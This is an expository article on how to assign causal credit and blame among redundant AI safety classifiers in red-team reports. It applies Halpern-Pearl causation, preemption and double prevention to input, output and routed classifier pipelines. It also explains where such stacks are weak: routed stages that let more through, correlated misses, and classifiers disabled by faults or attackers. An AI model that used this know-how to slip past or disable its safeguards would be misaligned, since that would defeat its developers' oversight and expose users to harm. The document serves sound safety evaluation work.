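# Causal responsibility among redundant safety classifiers in red-team reports

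## How layered safety classifiers work and how a cause is tested for

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely the text entering or leaving an AI model is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run several such safeguards around one model, so a harmful answer reaches the user only if all of them miss it. The safeguards are redundant, meaning that one can stop what another lets through. This makes the service safer, but it also makes it harder to tell which safeguard was responsible for an outcome. If testers ask for something dangerous and get nothing, two safeguards might each have been enough to stop them, and it is then unclear which one to credit. If one safeguard misses the request and another catches it, someone has to decide how serious the miss was. Philosophers have argued over cases like these since the 1970s, often using poisoned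 coffee as the example, and their methods apply fairly directly to classifiers.

### The layers and their thresholds

Each safeguard in such a pipeline is a layer. An input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers. The model is also a layer, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. An output classifier scores the answer, often piece by piece as the model writes it, and can cut it off. Real stacks can have more layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a stack of seven safeguards that included probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations instead of text. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request, because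 some answers look harmless on their own.

A classifier gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the layer blocks text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Both research groups chose their thresholds by limiting how much harmless text would be blocked. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their first comparison so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned theirs to block 1% of a set of 805 general instructions. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get through, followed from those thresholds. It therefore describes a classifier at a particular threshold, and an operator can change it without retraining anything.

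That choice is under commercial pressure. An earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited where the company could use it, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced this to 0.05%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85%. In a fallback, a less capable model takes over after a question is flagged.

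### Sequential, parallel and routed pipelines

A layer's contribution depends on which inputs reach it. In a sequential pipeline, later layers receive only the inputs that earlier layers passed, and Alotaibi and Ahmed describe deployed stacks as running this way. In a parallel pipeline, every layer receives every input. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different models, in which detectors for jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safeguards) and personal data start at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest check. If a safety rule fires, the software returns a ready-made reply without contacting any model.

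In a routed pipeline, a later layer receives only what an earlier one forwards to it, usually to reduce computing costs. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline with three stages: a list of text patterns, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a larger one that needs a graphics processor. Each stage can block, allow or escalate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's model, gets the same effect by setting two thresholds and sending inputs that score between them to a more expensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues sent all traffic through a light classifier and about 10% of it on to a heavier one. Together with other optimisations, this cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with their single exchange classifier.

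Routing affects what the pipeline blocks as well as its running cost. If the screening stage can only escalate requests, and the second stage receives only what was escalated, a miss at either stage lets a harmful request through. For example, if the screen misses 10% of harmful requests and the second stage misses 20% of what it receives, 28% get through. That is the 10% the screen never forwarded plus a fifth of the remaining 90%. If the same two classifiers ran in sequence and either could block a request, only 2% would get through. This explains why Cunningham and colleagues set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. Two classifiers routed this way are not redundant, and it is often better to treat them as a single layer when assigning responsibility.

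Both designs are common. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 19 layered defences, seven were routed, six had stages that each received their own inputs regardless of the others, three were sequential, and the rest did not specify. In 16 of the 19, the parts were measured by removing or isolating them. Large commercial services combine the designs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. Only conversations that do are passed to a slower "safety reasoner", which decides whether to block. The model also has its own trained refusals, so the service as a whole is redundant even though the routed pair is not.

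### What red teams record

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system so that its developer learns of weaknesses early. It mainly looks for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most of the prohibited requests in a field. Its report normally records which version the team attacked, what inside information the testers had, how many hours or queries they used, what counted as success and how often they succeeded.

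Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, as scored on a rubric. Against the older system, with its separate input and output classifiers, testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against the exchange classifier alone they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, and against the two-stage cascade 5 in 569,000. These results are useful for choosing between systems, but they do not measure how much the older system's input and output classifiers each contributed to its successes.

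Developers publish many such results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. The 2026 cards mix figures for a single layer, for the whole system and for tests with some layers turned off, so readers have to check which configuration each figure describes.

To test a model's own refusals, developers switch off the other safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attacks on the model alone and warns that the result "only measures one layer of robustness". Astra refused 97.3% of adversarial prompts on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports tests without production safeguards. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, and to 99.53% once Anthropic added the standing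 instructions it uses on its consumer site. Anthropic also turned safeguards off for its cybersecurity capability tests, which were meant to measure what the underlying model can do.

Outside testers mostly attack the assembled system. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, reported that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that this figure pools outright blocks with "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering, so it combines the effects of the classifier and the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* separately covers the model's answers without the safeguards and its refusals with them.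 Without the safeguards, the model on OpenAI's programming interface occasionally gave potentially hazardous information.

Public evaluators also report on whole systems. The British government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, describes its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic as end-to-end. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a headline measure in the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report is the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. In its guidance, UK AISI recommends that developers combine all their evidence into one justification that the safeguards meet their requirements. Assessing the whole system is sensible when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show what each layer did.

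OpenAI ran the best universal jailbreak from its automated search against GPT-5.6 on a set of cybersecurity tasks, with blocking off and with blocking on. With blocking off, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as the model's 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it succeeded on 10.0%, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. The blocking system as a whole therefore had a large effect on this attack.

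OpenAI also breaks down recall, the share of harmful examples that its monitor flags, by the point at which the monitor acts:

| Field | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Four private organisations tested Astra, and OpenAI gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. That feedback could be used to work out which layer stopped which attack. The published finding is that none of the four found a jailbreak that met the severity criteria, which covers only the stack as a whole.

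### A pipeline with two layers

In a simple example, an input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, and an output classifier misses 20% of the harmful answers that such requests produce. The two run in sequence, and either can block. The model complies with every request that reaches it, so the classifiers are the only two layers. If they miss independently of each other, 1,000 harmful requests divide as follows.

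| What the layers would do | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both would block | 720 | safe |
| Only the input classifier would block | 180 | safe |
| Only the output classifier would block | 80 | safe |
| Neither would block | 20 | harm |

The output classifier never runs on the 900 requests that the input classifier blocks, because the model never answers them. The service's log records only 900 input blocks, 80 output blocks and 20 harmful answers, so a tester can't use it to separate the 720 blocked requests that the output classifier would also have blocked from the 180 it would have missed. To separate them, the tester has to let the model answer the blocked requests in a closed environment and run the output classifier on the results. The 80 requests in the third row are near misses, cases in which one layer misses a request and another blocks it.

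Assuming that the layers' misses are independent simplifies the calculation but probably overstates the protection. For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share that passes both as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With the example's rates, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. At zero correlation, 20 requests in 1,000 get through. At a correlation of two thirds, the highest these rates allow, 100 get through because the output classifier misses everything that the input classifier misses and so adds no protection.

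OpenAI's monitor figures suggest that real layers can come close to that extreme. If "overall" counts an example flagged at either point, and all three figures for a field come from the same examples, independent misses would give an overall recall of 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The actual figures are 94.8% and 80.6%. On the same assumptions, about 96% of what the monitor missed in the answer on the cybersecurity set, it had also missed in the prompt. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them. The example keeps the independent numbers because they make the arithmetic easy.

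### Causal models and the but-for test

To ask which layer caused an outcome, one needs a way to work out what would have happened otherwise. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, sets out the standard tool. A causal model is a set of variables together with a set of equations that say how each depends on the others. Each value of a variable stands for an event that happens or fails to happen. For the example pipeline, five variables are enough:

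- R = 1 if the request is harmful
- C = 1 if the model complies, or would comply if the request reached it
- M₁ = 1 if the input classifier misses
- M₂ = 1 if the output classifier misses, or would miss if it received the answer
- H = 1 if a harmful answer reaches the user

Each variable is 0 otherwise. The equation for harm is

H = R × C × M₁ × M₂

The product equals 1 only if every factor does, so 15 of the 16 possible combinations are safe. The four factors are exogenous, meaning that their values are set outside the model, and they determine H.

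A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Computing one means replacing the equation for the variable in question with the new value, leaving every other equation alone, and recalculating. In the near miss in the third row of the table, R = 1, C = 1, M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 0, so H = 0. If the output classifier had missed as well, M₂ would be 1 and H would be 1. The change only runs forward, so the altered verdict doesn't imply that the request was different.

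Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Hitchcock calls this relation counterfactual dependence. Y depends on X if overriding X with some other value would have changed the value of Y. In the near miss, the output classifier's block is a but-for cause of safety. So is the input classifier's block in the second row, where the output classifier would have missed.

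In the first row, by contrast, both classifiers would block, so M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 0. Overriding M₁ with 1 leaves H at 0, because the output classifier catches the answer. Overriding M₂ instead also leaves H at 0, so neither verdict is a but-for cause of safety. This case accounts for 720 of the 980 safe outcomes, which means that neither layer passes the test in nearly three quarters of the pipeline's successes.

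Hitchcock uses a murder to show why this troubles philosophers. An assassin poisons the coffee of a victim, who drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not poisoned it, a backup would have. Overriding the assassin's act would therefore not prevent the death, so the death does not depend on that act. Yet people judge that the assassin caused it. They have in mind an actual cause, which is an event that caused this outcome on this occasion, whether or not it was a but-for cause. Defining an actual cause takes more than a single override.

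Critics also object that the test counts too many things as causes. Some philosophers deny that preventing something or failing to act is ever genuine causation, even when the outcome depends on it, and Hitchcock leaves the matter open. The dispute matters for classifiers because a block is a prevention and a miss is a failure to act.

A causal model can also go wrong in how it defines its variables. Hitchcock warns against using one variable for "who poisoned the coffee", with the assassin and the backup as its two values. The two poisonings are distinct events, and a single variable hides that one prevents the other. A log with a single "blocked by" field has the same flaw. It records "input classifier" for all 900 blocked requests and has no place to record what the output classifier would have done.

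In the table's last row, both classifiers miss and the harmful answer gets out. Changing either miss to a block would reduce H to 0, so each miss is a but-for cause of the harm. Harm occurs only when every layer misses, so every layer's miss is a cause of any harmful outcome. Under the same equation, no layer gets credit for most safe outcomes, because one block is enough to prevent harm. This raises the question of whether blame for harm and credit for safety should follow the same pattern.

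## Which layer prevented the output, and which let it through

For most safe outcomes, no layer counts as a cause under the but-for test, partly because the test is crude. When an input classifier blocks a request and the output classifier behind it never runs, most people would credit the input classifier, and a good account of causation should explain why. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential account that does.

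### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

An outcome can fail to depend on its cause as things stand, and yet depend on it once something else in the situation changes. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, built their 2005 definition on this idea. It applies to one occasion, described by one causal model. Write X = x for the candidate cause, such as "the input classifier blocks", and φ for the outcome, such as "no harmful answer reaches the user". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

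- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the model's variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that
  - (a) if X had been x′ and W had been w′, φ would not have happened, and
  - (b) if X had kept its actual value x, φ would still have happened, whichever variables in W took their values from w′ and whichever variables in Z returned to their actual values.
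- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, [Y ← y]φ means that φ would hold after an intervention that gives Y the value y. With z* for the actual values of Z, the two halves of AC2 are:

(a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ

(b) [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for all W′ ⊆ W and Z′ ⊆ Z

AC3 matters because X can stand for several events at once. Without it, "dropped a match and sneezed" would count as the cause of a forest fire. AC2(a) is the but-for test, run in circumstances that may differ from the actual ones. Alone, it would count almost anything as a cause, because one could keep altering the circumstances until the outcome depended on it. AC2(b) checks that the alterations have not interfered with the process that actually produced the outcome.

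Condition (b) requires φ to hold for every subset of W because of a counterexample to the 2001 version of the definition. Halpern and Pearl's example involves guns, but a routed pipeline has the same structure. Suppose a screen forwards a request to a heavier classifier, the heavier classifier misses it, and the model refuses anyway. The forwarding had nothing to do with the safe outcome. The 2001 version still counts it as a cause, because safety would depend on the forwarding if the heavier classifier had flagged the request and the model had complied. The 2005 version also requires checking what happens when only the model's refusal is changed. In that case the heavier classifier misses the request, as it actually did, and harm follows despite the forwarding, so the forwarding does not count as a cause.

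Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, kept AC1 and AC3 and replaced AC2 with something simpler:

- AC2 (modified): There is a set W of variables and a value x′ such that, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, φ would not have happened.

The modified version lets an analyst freeze other variables at their actual values but not change them. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, because the outcome happens by definition when everything has its actual value. The modified version is stricter than the 2005 version. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is also a cause under the 2005 version, and that every but-for cause is a cause under both. *Actual Causality*, a BSPS review of Halpern's later book, notes that Halpern prefers the modified version. Halpern concedes, however, that no definition can be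 convincingly proved right, only shown to be useful.

Applied to the four outcomes of the example pipeline, the tests pick out these causes:

| Outcome | But-for test | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would block, in sequence | neither block | the input classifier's block | the input classifier's block |
| Both block, in parallel | neither block | each block | the two blocks together |
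| Input classifier misses, output classifier blocks | the output classifier's block | the output classifier's block | the output classifier's block |
| Both miss | each miss | each miss | each miss |

### When both would block and the second never runs

The original equation for harm, H = R × C × M₁ × M₂, treats the two classifiers alike, so it can't represent a sequential pipeline in which one acts and thereby keeps the other from acting. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that to argue that one event was the cause and another was not, one needs a variable whose value depends on which event produced the outcome.

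For the pipeline, that variable can be B₂, which is 1 if the output classifier actually receives an answer and blocks it. For a harmful request with which the model would comply, the equations become:

B₂ = M₁ × (1 − M₂)

H = M₁ × (1 − B₂)

These give the same H as before for every combination of verdicts. They also separate a classifier that would have blocked from one that did. (Halpern and Pearl let only variables with equations be causes, so M₁ and M₂ need equations too. Ones that copy their values from background conditions are enough.)

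When both classifiers would block, M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 0. The output classifier receives nothing, so B₂ = 0 and H = 0. The but-for test fails because changing M₁ to 1 also changes B₂ to 1, which leaves H at 0. Holding B₂ at 0 while changing M₁ to 1, however, makes H = 1. That is, if the input classifier had missed the request and the output classifier had still not blocked anything, the harmful answer would have reached the user. The input classifier's block is therefore a cause of safety under the modified definition, and so under the 2005 definition too.

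The output classifier's readiness to block (M₂ = 0) does not count as a cause of H = 0. When the input classifier blocks, H is 0 whatever the value of M₂, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change this. The 2005 definition lets us suppose that the input classifier missed, which would make H depend on M₂. But part (b) requires H to stay 0 when B₂ is returned to its actual value of 0. This condition fails, because with B₂ at 0 the answer gets out even though M₂ = 0.

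Philosophers call this preemption, because the input classifier brings about the outcome and keeps its backup from acting. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, reaches the same conclusion about a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The trainee shoots and the victim dies. Hitchcock calls a route from cause to outcome active if the outcome depends on the cause once the intermediate variables on all other routes are frozen. The trainee's shot kills the victim but also makes the supervisor's shot unnecessary. These two effects cancel, so the victim would have died whether or not the trainee fired. If we freeze the supervisor's inaction, the death does depend on the trainee's shot, just as freezing B₂ reveals the dependence in the pipeline.

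Holding the backup's inaction fixed is an ordinary supposition for a classifier, since output classifiers time out or crash, and one that did so would leave B₂ at 0. The corresponding supposition does seem strained in some of the philosophers' cases. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, discusses two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. To show that Suzy's throw was the cause, one has to imagine Billy's rock flying straight at an intact bottle and somehow not hitting it, which Collins finds a little weird.

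A moral argument also supports crediting the layer that acted. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) retells Harry Frankfurt's story about a neuroscientist who wants Jones to behave in a certain way and will take control of his brain if he is about to do anything else. Jones does what she wants unprompted, so she never intervenes. His behaviour didn't depend on his own initial state of mind, since she would have produced it anyway, but it was still his. Lewis concludes that preemptive causation is enough for responsibility, even without dependence.

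Lewis's own test for the preempting cause works less well for classifiers. He counts one event as influencing another if small changes in when or how the first happens would change when or how the second happens. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, the bottle would have broken differently, whereas a change to Billy's rock would have made almost no difference. A classifier's verdict has only two values, and the safe outcome is that nothing harmful comes out, so there is little detail to vary. Collins raises a similar problem with a wizard who can cast only one spell, at only one time, and whose spell preempts another wizard's identical one. The spell is still a cause, but Lewis's test can't show this because the spell can't be changed slightly.

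The service's log, which attributes 900 blocks to the input classifier, is therefore right about the actual cause in every case. The block was also a but-for cause in only 180 cases. The log is misleading only if someone reads it as a count of harms that would have happened without the input classifier.

### When both block in parallel

Suppose the operator rebuilds the pipeline so that the model answers every request, both classifiers always run, and the user sees the answer only if neither blocks. When both block, neither has stopped the other from running, so the block is overdetermined, and the simpler equation H = M₁ × M₂ describes it adequately.

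The two definitions give different answers when both classifiers block the output. Under the 2005 version, we may suppose that the output classifier had missed. A block by the input classifier would then mean safety and a miss would mean harm, so the input classifier's block is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the output classifier's block. Under the modified version, when we test the input classifier's block, we may only hold the output classifier's verdict at its actual value, a block (M₂ = 0). The outcome is then safe whatever the input classifier does. Because we have to change both verdicts to get harm, the cause is the pair of blocks, and each block is only part of a cause.

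Philosophers disagree about which answer is better. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer argues that when two rocks break a window at the same moment, each throw is a cause by itself, which fits the 2005 verdict. Hitchcock reports that Lewis had no clear intuition about such cases and set them aside. Under Hitchcock's own test for active routes, neither event alone counts as a cause, but both do under a weaker version he offers.

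The modified definition is more practical for red-team reports because, as Halpern points out, it can distinguish cases where either of two events would have been enough from cases where both were necessary. Under the 2005 version, each block is a cause of safety when both classifiers block, and each miss is a cause of harm when both miss, so "cause" covers events that were necessary for the outcome as well as events that were not. A reader told that the input classifier "prevented" an output may well assume that removing it would have mattered. "The two classifiers together prevented it" is less likely to mislead. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes another remedy, which is to give each layer a numerical share of responsibility.

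The modified definition also limits the causal role of blocks that were never needed. Suppose an input classifier working alone blocks a harmless request. Under the 2005 definition, the block is a cause of the absence of harm, because it would have made the difference if the request had been harmful. Halpern gives a similar example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Most people deny that the antidote saved the drinker. Under the modified definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern finds this not unreasonable but accepts that intuitions differ, and suggests also considering how normal the imagined alternative is. An operator who counted every block as a prevented harm would include the classifier's false alarms in the total.

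Whether a pipeline is overdetermined depends on how the software combines the verdicts. Halpern and Pearl discuss a major and a sergeant who both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who charges. Both orders are causes if the corporal simply responds to them, but if the corporal ignores the sergeant whenever the major speaks, the major's order alone is the cause, and the model must include an extra variable for the sergeant's *effective* order. Similarly, if two classifiers run in parallel but the software acts on whichever flag arrives first, or always gives one classifier priority, one verdict preempts the other, and the layer whose verdict took effect is the cause.

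The way a log records blocks can also change which classifier counts as a cause. Halpern shows that under the modified definition, adding variables for how an outcome came about can turn parts of causes into causes. If the model has separate variables for "only the input classifier flagged", "only the output classifier flagged" and "both flagged", the analyst can hold the first two at 0. Changing either classifier's verdict then leaves no recorded reason for a block, so each verdict is a cause. If the only added variable is "the output classifier flagged and the input classifier did not", the input classifier's verdict is the sole cause, and the output classifier's isn't even part of one. A log that credits the input classifier whenever both flag makes this second model a likely choice. Halpern considers such sensitivity a feature, since the variables express what the analyst cares about,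 but it also gives readers of the report a reason to ask who designed the log.

### When the input classifier misses and the output classifier blocks

In the 80 near misses, the output classifier's block is a but-for cause of safety, so every definition counts it as a cause.

The input classifier's miss caused the output classifier to block, because the model would not have produced an answer to block if the input classifier had caught the prompt. The block caused the safe outcome. If causation were transitive, so that a cause of a cause was always itself a cause, the miss would also have caused the safe outcome, and the input classifier's maker could claim credit for it.

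Neither Halpern-Pearl definition has this result. Meeting AC2 would require circumstances in which a block by the input classifier led to harm, and there are none, because H = M₁ × (1 − B₂) is 0 whenever M₁ is 0. Hitchcock gives an example with the same equations. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking caused the hiker's survival, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, because without it the hiker would never have been in danger.

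Assuming that causation is transitive does no harm in ordinary cases, because the last event in a chain also depends directly on the first. Lewis had a further reason to assume it, since he used it in 1973 to deal with preemption. The victim's death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet in mid-flight, which depends on the shot, so a chain connects the two. Hitchcock replies that holding the supervisor's inaction fixed gives the same verdict without any chain. Once preemption no longer requires transitivity, there is little reason to accept what transitivity implies about boulders.

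Lewis still defends the principle that causation is transitive. He observes that the supposed counterexamples share a pattern in which Black makes a move against Red, Red counters it, and Red wins. Black's move caused the countermove, which caused the victory. Lewis accepts that Black's move was therefore among the causes of Red's victory, because it settled that the victory would come about in one way rather than another. He adds that moves often backfire, and that historians routinely trace chains of events without checking whether the end depended on the beginning. He admits some ambivalence, which he attributes partly to the lingering idea that an effect must depend on its cause. On his view, a prompt that the input classifier misses and the output classifier blocks is a cause of the safe outcome.

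Halpern and Pearl reject the step from "caused the victory to happen this way" to "caused the victory". In one of their examples, heavy April rain kept a forest from burning in May, so it burned in June instead. The rain was a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire. This seems the better view, and it lets a tester write accurately that the input classifier's miss caused the pipeline to stop the request at the output stage, but did not cause the pipeline to stop the request.

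Refusing to count a miss, which is a failure to act, as a cause would not rescue transitivity, because transitivity can fail even when the intermediate step is an action. The philosopher Ned Hall saw a tension between transitivity and counting omissions as causes, and proposed two concepts of causation, production, which is transitive, and dependence, which isn't. Halpern and Pearl answer with one of Hall's stories. A doctor treats a patient on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor gives no second dose, which would have been fatal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's omission and the omission kept the patient alive, but Monday's treatment did not keep the patient alive, since the illness wasn't fatal. They then change the story so that stopping a course of treatment is fatal. Tuesday's doctor now acts instead of holding back, and transitivity still fails.

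A few pipeline designs do cause difficulty. Hitchcock notes that adding a variable for the boulder's presence a metre from the hiker's head can make the boulder seem to have saved the hiker's life. If one holds the boulder there but supposes that it never fell, the hiker has no warning and dies. The same reasoning fails in the example pipeline because the output classifier reacts to the answer itself, so it still blocks a harmful answer whose existence is held fixed. But suppose the output classifier runs only when the input classifier signals that it has passed a request. If one holds the answer's existence fixed and supposes that the input classifier had blocked the request, no signal arrives, the output classifier doesn't run, and the answer gets out. Both definitions then count the input classifier's miss as a cause of safety. Hitchcock avoids this result by excluding possibilities too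 remote to take seriously, here a model that answers a request its own pipeline has blocked. Whether that is remote depends on how well the engineers built the system.

None of this settles how serious the miss was. A miss can be serious without having caused anything bad on the occasion in question.

### When both miss

In the remaining 20 cases, each miss is a but-for cause of the harm and therefore a cause under both definitions. The pair of misses is not an additional cause, because AC3 excludes a combination when one member meets the other conditions by itself.

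So neither maker can excuse its classifier's miss by saying that the other classifier should have caught the request. The order of the misses doesn't matter, and neither do the classifiers' overall miss rates of 20% and 10%. Halpern gives a similar example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes of the deaths, even though one dumped more.

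The list of causes can grow too long. Halpern and Pearl consider a patient whose doctor forgets to treat him in a hospital where 99 other doctors could also have treated him. If the causal model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes of his staying ill. Halpern and Pearl would leave the other 99 out of the model because only one doctor was responsible for treating him. A red team faces the same choice when it decides whether to include a safeguard such as an account-level monitor that could have suspended the user earlier.

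### A catch in front of a wall

Under the verdict on preemption, an input classifier gets full causal credit for what it blocked, even when the output classifier would have blocked all of it. Two cases test whether this verdict always holds. In both, a fielder catches a ball that is flying towards a window. In the first, a second fielder stands behind, ready to catch it, and most people say that the actual catch kept the window safe. In the second, a solid brick wall stands between the fielder and the window, and most people's first reaction is that the catch made no difference because the window was never in danger. Michael McDermott introduced the wall case in 1995, and Collins compared it with the second-fielder case in 2000.

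The two cases are difficult to treat differently because they have the same equations. In each, the catch stops the ball and keeps a backup from stopping it, as in the sequential pipeline. So if the catch is a cause when the backup is a fielder, it should also be a cause when the backup is a wall.

The cases matter for pipelines because an output classifier can be more like a fielder or more like a wall. In the example, 180 of the input classifier's 900 blocks made the difference between safety and harm. If an improved output classifier missed only one answer in a thousand, and its misses were still independent, only about one of the 900 blocks would make that difference. We might then be tempted to say that the input classifier no longer prevents anything, even though it would still make the same 900 blocks.

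One reply is that the catch did protect the window, even though the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. If the catch didn't protect the window, then presumably the wall did, but the ball never reached the wall. Likewise, an output classifier that never ran can't have prevented the output. If we deny credit to the input classifier in all these cases, no layer caused the safe outcome, which seems worse than crediting a layer that turned out to be dispensable. Someone who takes this view can explain the reluctance to credit the catch as a confusion between causing an outcome and being necessary for it. Anyone who accepts preemption already has to distinguish the two.

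Halpern and Pearl attribute the disagreement to the choice of model. The catch is a cause if the model treats the wall as a variable and it is reasonable to consider a missed catch with no wall behind it. If the analyst takes the wall for granted, the window is safe whatever the fielder does, so the catch is not a cause. They quote Lewis, who thought both answers should be available ("We are ambivalent"), and regard their treatment as a formal expression of that ambivalence. Collins's contrast also fits their account, since it is much easier to imagine a fielder dropping a ball than a wall letting one through.

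A red team has less freedom than a philosopher in choosing how to model the layers. Its job is to find inputs that the layers miss, so it has to take seriously the possibility that any given layer fails. A miss rate of one in a thousand on a standard test set is also little evidence of how a classifier will handle a prompt written to defeat it. For a red team, even a very good output classifier is therefore like a second fielder who might miss the catch, and the input classifier in front of it still gets credit for preventing the output.

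When a red team tests in a closed environment, nothing the model writes can reach the public, whatever the classifiers do. Testers still rightly report that a classifier stopped an output, because they leave the closed environment out of their causal model and ask what would have happened in the deployed service. A developer that treats an output classifier as a barrier that cannot fail makes the opposite choice by building the classifier's success into the causal model as a fixed fact. The developer would need evidence that the classifier holds under attack, which is what the red team is meant to gather.

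## When a fault or an attack stops a classifier from blocking

A classifier can let a harmful answer through without misjudging it, because it crashed or timed out, or because an attacker disabled it. If the classifier would otherwise have blocked the answer, whatever disabled it prevented a prevention. Philosophers call this double prevention and disagree about whether it is a kind of causation. A report on such an incident has to describe both the request that led to the harmful answer and the fault or attack that let the answer through, and decide whether to call both causes.

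### A bomber, an escort and a fault

In Ned Hall's standard example, Suzy sets out to bomb an enemy target, and Billy escorts her in a fighter plane. An enemy interceptor would have shot Suzy down, but Billy shoots it down first, and she destroys the target. The bombing depends on Billy, since the target would have survived if he had not fired, but he does nothing to the target, the bomb or Suzy's plane.

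Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers at least two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test checks. The other is production, in which one event helps bring about another. Most causes involve both, as when Suzy dropped the bomb. The assassin with a backup produced the death, but the death did not depend on the poisoning. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, although the shot did not help produce it.

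The same thing can happen in the two-layer pipeline. Suppose the input classifier misses a request and the model writes a harmful answer. The output classifier would have blocked the answer, but a fault had switched it off. Let D = 1 if a fault has disabled the output classifier, and J = 1 if the classifier would misjudge the answer when working. The answer gets past this layer if either is true:

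M₂ = 1 − (1 − D)(1 − J)

In this incident M₁ = 1, D = 1 and J = 0, so M₂ = 1 and the harmful answer reaches the user. Changing D to 0 makes M₂ = 0 and prevents the harm, so the fault is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under both Halpern-Pearl definitions. But the fault did not generate or send any text. In Hall's terms, the harm depended on the fault, but the request and the model produced it.

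The service's log doesn't show the value of J, so a tester has to repair the classifier and run it on the saved answer at the threshold in use at the time. Otherwise the tester can report only that the classifier was off, not whether it would have helped.

### Whether the fault is a cause

Lewis thought that dependence of this kind is causation. In his example from *Causation as Influence*, billiard balls 1 and 2 collide. If they had not, ball 1 would have gone on to hit ball 3, and ball 3 would never have hit ball 4. Nothing travels from the first collision to the collision of 3 and 4, but Lewis counts the first as a cause of the second because the second would not have happened without it. He accepts that causes of this sort act at a distance, and that whether an event is such a cause depends on its surroundings. If some other obstruction would have stopped ball 1 anyway, the later collision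 would not have depended on the earlier one.

Mumford and Anjum (2009), in *Double Prevention and Powers*, think this is too much to accept. They list four consequences of counting double prevention as causation:

- Whether one event caused another can depend on things other than those two events.
- A cause need not be connected to its effect by a continuous chain.
- Absences can be causes.
- A cause can act across a gap in space and time.

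The disabled classifier has all four features. Whether the fault caused harm depends on what the input classifier did. No process runs from the disabled classifier to the user's screen. The classifier's failure to return a verdict is an absence. The fault may also have occurred hours earlier on another machine.

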